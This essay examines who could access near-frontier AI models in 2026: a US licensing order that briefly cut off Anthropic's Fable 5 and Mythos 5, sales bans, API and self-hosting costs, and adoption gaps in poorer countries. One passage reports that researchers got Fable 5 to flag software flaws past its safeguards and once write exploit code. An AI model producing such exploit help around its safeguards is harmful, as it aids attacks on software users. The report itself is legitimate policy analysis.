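Hacking is now a regulatory matter too. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts expected China to change its approach to open-weight models, perhaps soon. In mid-October, about a week before K3.1 Pro came out, Beijing proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have removed its hacking data before the draft appeared, but it could have anticipated the rules. Baptista notes that the draft is still open for comment. If the final version counts publishing weights as an export, Chinese labs may have to remove hacking data however many chips they have.

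## Who gets to use models close to the frontier

Access to models close to the frontier depends largely on price and quotas, but also on the user's country and sometimes on the nationality of the company that owns the user's employer. For reasons unrelated to the chip shortage, the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two strongest models in June 2026. For almost three weeks, nobody could use the one Anthropic sold to the public. Beijing later drafted export rules for hacking tools.

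### The June directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

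The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the order, a letter from the Commerce Department, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person worldwide. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way to make Fable 5 point out software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

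| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires licences, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The "trusted partners" were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June, when Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) set out the terms of Fable 5's return. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to set aside a share of its own compute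 for official testing. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits.

The order may have achieved little. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic badly wanted its products back, so it was not a neutral judge. But if its results are right, the US government blocked foreigners from using a capability that a Chinese model already offered them.

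The dates also weaken an argument from the dispute over Kimi K3. The Moonshot employee who joked about building a frontier model in 15 days counted from Fable's return on 1 July, but the public had already been able to use Fable 5 for three days in June, five weeks before K3 came out.

### Whether remote use is an export

Mayer Brown calls the legal theory behind the letter novel. The Commerce Department had held for years that a foreigner who uses software over the internet, without receiving the code, does not receive an export. Three of its advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it had none. Even the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had covered only the weights of the strongest closed models.

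One of the two powers the letter cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description and press reports.

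At the US government's request, a second American developer released its new models on 26 June first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that the practice will stay limited to one company or one administration.

### Sales bans by country and by owner

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it has never needed an order to keep it out. Since September 2025, its ban has also covered Chinese-controlled companies in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the ban to any firm more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. A Hungarian car-parts maker with a 60 percent Chinese owner can't buy Claude, but one with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder probably can, unless that shareholder controls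 it in some other way.

Anthropic's reasons are that Chinese law can compel companies to hand over data, and that subsidiaries could use Claude for military work or distillation. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China either. RTÉ reports that some people there reach American chatbots through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Others presumably buy from resellers. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Those customers can lose access whenever Anthropic closes an account.

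The bans are the companies' own policy and would exist with or without a chip shortage. But the bans make the shortage worse for Chinese labs, because almost everyone in China who wants a good model has to get it from a domestic provider.

### Free users in China

Free users in China can choose among several capable chatbots, and those who ask a few questions a day get nearly everything without paying. But a lab can reduce the service overnight. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek hasn't disclosed whether it will lift its November limits.

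Heavy users could in principle avoid those limits very cheaply by using an API. Suppose a student revising a 60,000-token thesis asks for 50 changes in a day and gets a 1,000-token reply to each. On DeepSeek's API, with most of the text cached, this would cost roughly 12 cents at September's peak prices. But the student would need an API account and a program to send the requests, and most chatbot users have neither. For them, the lack of a simple paid plan is a bigger obstacle than the price.

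### Paying developers

Developers who buy tokens through an API have the widest choice. Outside China, they can use almost any model, from V4.1-Flash to Fable 5. The 20-request agent task priced earlier costs about 3 cents on V4.1-Flash, while on Fable 5 the output alone would cost 51 cents at the $50 per million tokens that Gordon reports. Developers in China can use domestic models and whatever resellers can supply.

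DeepSeek's small model was the most popular choice on OpenRouter in November, at 59.2 trillion tokens in one week. That is 5.9 billion a minute, about two-fifths of what OpenAI's whole API handled at the end of March. A high token count doesn't necessarily mean that many people use the model. The 20-request task involves 1.29 million tokens, most of them repeated history, so 59.2 trillion tokens amount to about 46 million such tasks. If each developer ran 200 of them every working day, or 1,000 a week, 46,000 developers would account for all the traffic, far fewer people than use ByteDance's Doubao.

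The total leaves out everyone who uses DeepSeek directly, and OpenRouter's price-conscious users make cheap models look more popular than they are. The total also doesn't measure revenue. At DeepSeek's September list prices, 46 million of these tasks would have brought in only $1.3 to $2.6 million.

Developers can lose access when prices rise or servers are overloaded, and peak pricing falls at different local times depending on where they live. A programmer in Nairobi pays DeepSeek's peak rate from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. But developers can often switch models with a small change to their software, and several companies usually host each open-weight model. This protects developers from a shortage at any one lab, but not from a worldwide one.

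### Large firms

Large American firms mix expensive and cheap models. Gordon reports that the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, says it halved its AI spending by moving more employees to the Chinese models Kimi and GLM. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, gives Kimi its "lower-level work" in coding. Both accounts come from executives with a reason to sound thrifty, but they are consistent with OpenRouter data showing that Chinese models took 57 percent of American firms' tokens in one July week.

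Size also helps a firm get the best closed models. The American infrastructure operators on the government's list regained access to Mythos 5 five days before the public had Fable 5. Anthropic announced a partnership under which Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. An Indian freelancer can buy the same models but can't negotiate terms.

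Woodward and Rogoyski write that in June, businesses that had built the withdrawn models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually without any contractual remedy. Standard continuity plans assume that a supplier might fail, but here the supplier was working normally and could not legally provide the service. Companies that use Chinese models through American hosts face a similar risk, since Washington has talked of blacklisting Moonshot.

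### The cost of running a model oneself

Nobody can withdraw open weights that a company has already downloaded, but the company still needs somewhere to run them, so open weights may not remove these risks entirely.

At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

K3's published files take up 1.56 terabytes. A node of eight ordinary H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, and a node of the larger-memory variant has 1,128, so the model doesn't fit on either. The files are also slightly too large for two ordinary nodes, which have 1,536 gigabytes. The KV cache takes up additional memory.

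A server with eight B300s has 2,304 gigabytes of memory, enough for K3 and a good deal of cache. Renting one costs $783 a day at April's rates. A Chinese company can't legally import one, but it could run K3 on two H200 servers, which would cost more than 12 million yuan (about $1.8 million) in total at October's unofficial market prices.

The table compares renting a server with buying the same agent tasks through the developer's API. The second column uses a model the size of V4.1-Flash, whose 552 billion ordinary parameters take 276 gigabytes at four bits. It assumes rent of $2 an hour per H20 and DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

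| | Kimi K3 | Model the size of V4.1-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory for the weights at four bits | 1,400 GB | 276 GB |
| Server | eight B300s | eight H20s |
| Rent per day | $783 | $384 |
| API price of one agent task | $0.88 | $0.03 |
| Tasks per day at which renting becomes cheaper | about 890 | about 13,000 |

A small software team that runs 200 tasks a day would pay Moonshot $176, less than a quarter of the rent on a server. A company with five such teams could save money by renting its own. The server could easily handle the work, since 890 tasks a day come to about 13,000 tokens a second and SemiAnalysis measured more than six times that on a single B300 running V4-Pro. The estimate leaves out the engineers who keep the server running, so the break-even point is higher.

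The small model fits on one H20 node with almost 500 gigabytes to spare, but running it oneself rarely saves money because DeepSeek sells it cheaply. An owner would have to run 13,000 tasks a day on the node to save money. The reason to self-host a model of this size is to control the data and protect against being cut off.

For most people, then, published weights mean a choice of sellers, which is still valuable. Many companies sold K3, so a customer whom Moonshot turned away could buy it from another company and pay by the token. Price was the obstacle for customers who wanted the flat monthly fee that Moonshot had stopped offering.

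### Users in poorer countries

The best country-level figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the world figure at 17.8 percent. The table adds the second-quarter figures, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

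| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses, but the ratio has hardly moved because use has grown at nearly the same proportional rate in both groups. Neither column shows a slowdown in the South when Chinese labs started rationing, although this measure is too coarse to detect a fall in how much each person uses.

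Internet access accounts for about half of the difference in AI use between the Global North and South. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use shows that roughly 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI, which cuts the ratio from 1.79 to 1.3. Microsoft also blames poor electricity supply and a lack of digital skills. Its *AI Diffusion Report* adds language as a barrier, noting that countries such as Malawi and Laos use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. Cheaper tokens don't address any of these problems.

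AI use varies widely between countries, which the averages don't show. South Africa reached 23.1 percent in the first quarter and ranked 46th of 147 economies, according to IT-Online. Some of the poorest countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia had been below 10 percent in Microsoft's earlier report. Thailand was at 13.4 percent in the second quarter, the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported. Costa Rica, with 26.5 percent at the end of 2025, was the only Latin American country in the top 30, and no South Asian country was on the list. El Salvador had about a quarter more users in early 2026 than in the first half of 2025.

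Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) also estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 in Belarus, 49 in Cuba and 43 in Russia. DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft credits the free chatbot, which needs no credit card, and promotion through partners such as Huawei and telecoms companies.

Price can't fully explain DeepSeek's popularity, because ChatGPT also has a free version. DeepSeek's share is highest mostly in countries where American services face restrictions, and Republic World (2026) reports that its share was often higher where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. A user in Minsk may have chosen DeepSeek because nothing else was available, and a user in Kampala because it was already on the phone.

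These numbers should be read with some caution. Microsoft estimates them from usage data for its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. The estimates depend more on the adjustment in countries where most people go online by phone. The Chinese figure looks doubtful, given the size of Doubao's audience. The adoption measure counts a person who asked one question the same as one who uses AI all day.

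Free users in Africa depend on DeepSeek's spare chips as much as those in Hangzhou do, and the company offers neither group a paid plan. If DeepSeek introduces one, it will help only people who can pay online.

### Governments without a frontier lab

Governments worry most about losing access in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, because attackers will use them and defenders need comparable models. They describe foreign access as a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days, even from its allies. After the June order, the French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

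Their closest precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Building an independent alternative is much harder for AI, because the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can realistically control how they run models and where their data goes, but can't train models at the leaders' pace.

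Chinese labs saw an opening in the June order. Within days, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 with a post saying that "Frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Gordon reports that the company is courting governments that want to run models on their own hardware, and quotes the consultant George Chen, who says the restriction "really backfired". Chen says doubts about American policy are growing in Singapore and India.

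The cost of such a hedge is modest for a government, at about $286,000 a year to rent one server that can run K3 at April's prices. Getting the chips is harder. Washington's November rule requires more licences for chip sales to several countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, so a government that adopts an open Chinese model to escape Washington's control may still need Washington's approval for the hardware. Huawei, the obvious alternative supplier, can't make enough chips even for China.

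Beijing could also restrict access to new Chinese models. Governments that rely on these models could keep using the ones they have downloaded, but they would need new releases to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski mention that China might restrict future models if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. The October draft rules on AI hacking tools suggest this is a real possibility.

### Does scarcity spread capability or concentrate it?

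On one reading, the shortage has spread good AI more widely. Labs with few chips had to make each token cheaper, and they published their weights partly because they couldn't serve everyone. Gordon writes that the controls may have pushed Chinese prices down in this way. One result is V4.1-Flash, which costs a few cents per agent task.

Scarcity may instead concentrate good service among those who pay. Neither Moonshot's July pause nor DeepSeek's input limit applied to API customers, and only well-funded organisations can host K3 themselves.

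The order of events favours the second reading for the 2026 shortage. DeepSeek already had a free chatbot, open weights and a large following in Africa by the end of 2025, before the rush to agents. As the shortage worsened, DeepSeek raised its prices and restricted its free service, and Moonshot's new flagship cost far more than DeepSeek's models. Cheaper designs later reversed some of the price rise. Anthropic moved Fable 5 from subscriptions to credits in July, so well-supplied labs also reserve their best models for paying customers.

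If Chinese labs with plenty of chips would have closed their best models and charged American prices, then the chip shortage deserves credit for spreading access to models close to the frontier. That is doubtful, because Alibaba closed its flagship despite the shortage, and Moonshot would have wanted to become known with any number of chips. With more chips, the labs would probably have kept releasing open models and made their free services more generous.

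Paid access is now much cheaper than it sounds. The student with the thesis needs 12 cents a day and some software, while a K3 subscriber needs at least 49 yuan a month. Rationing hurts heavy users most when they can't pay online or don't know how to use an API. If DeepSeek sells a cheap plan with long inputs, many of those in China will get back what they lost in November, but a user in Uganda without a bank card will not.
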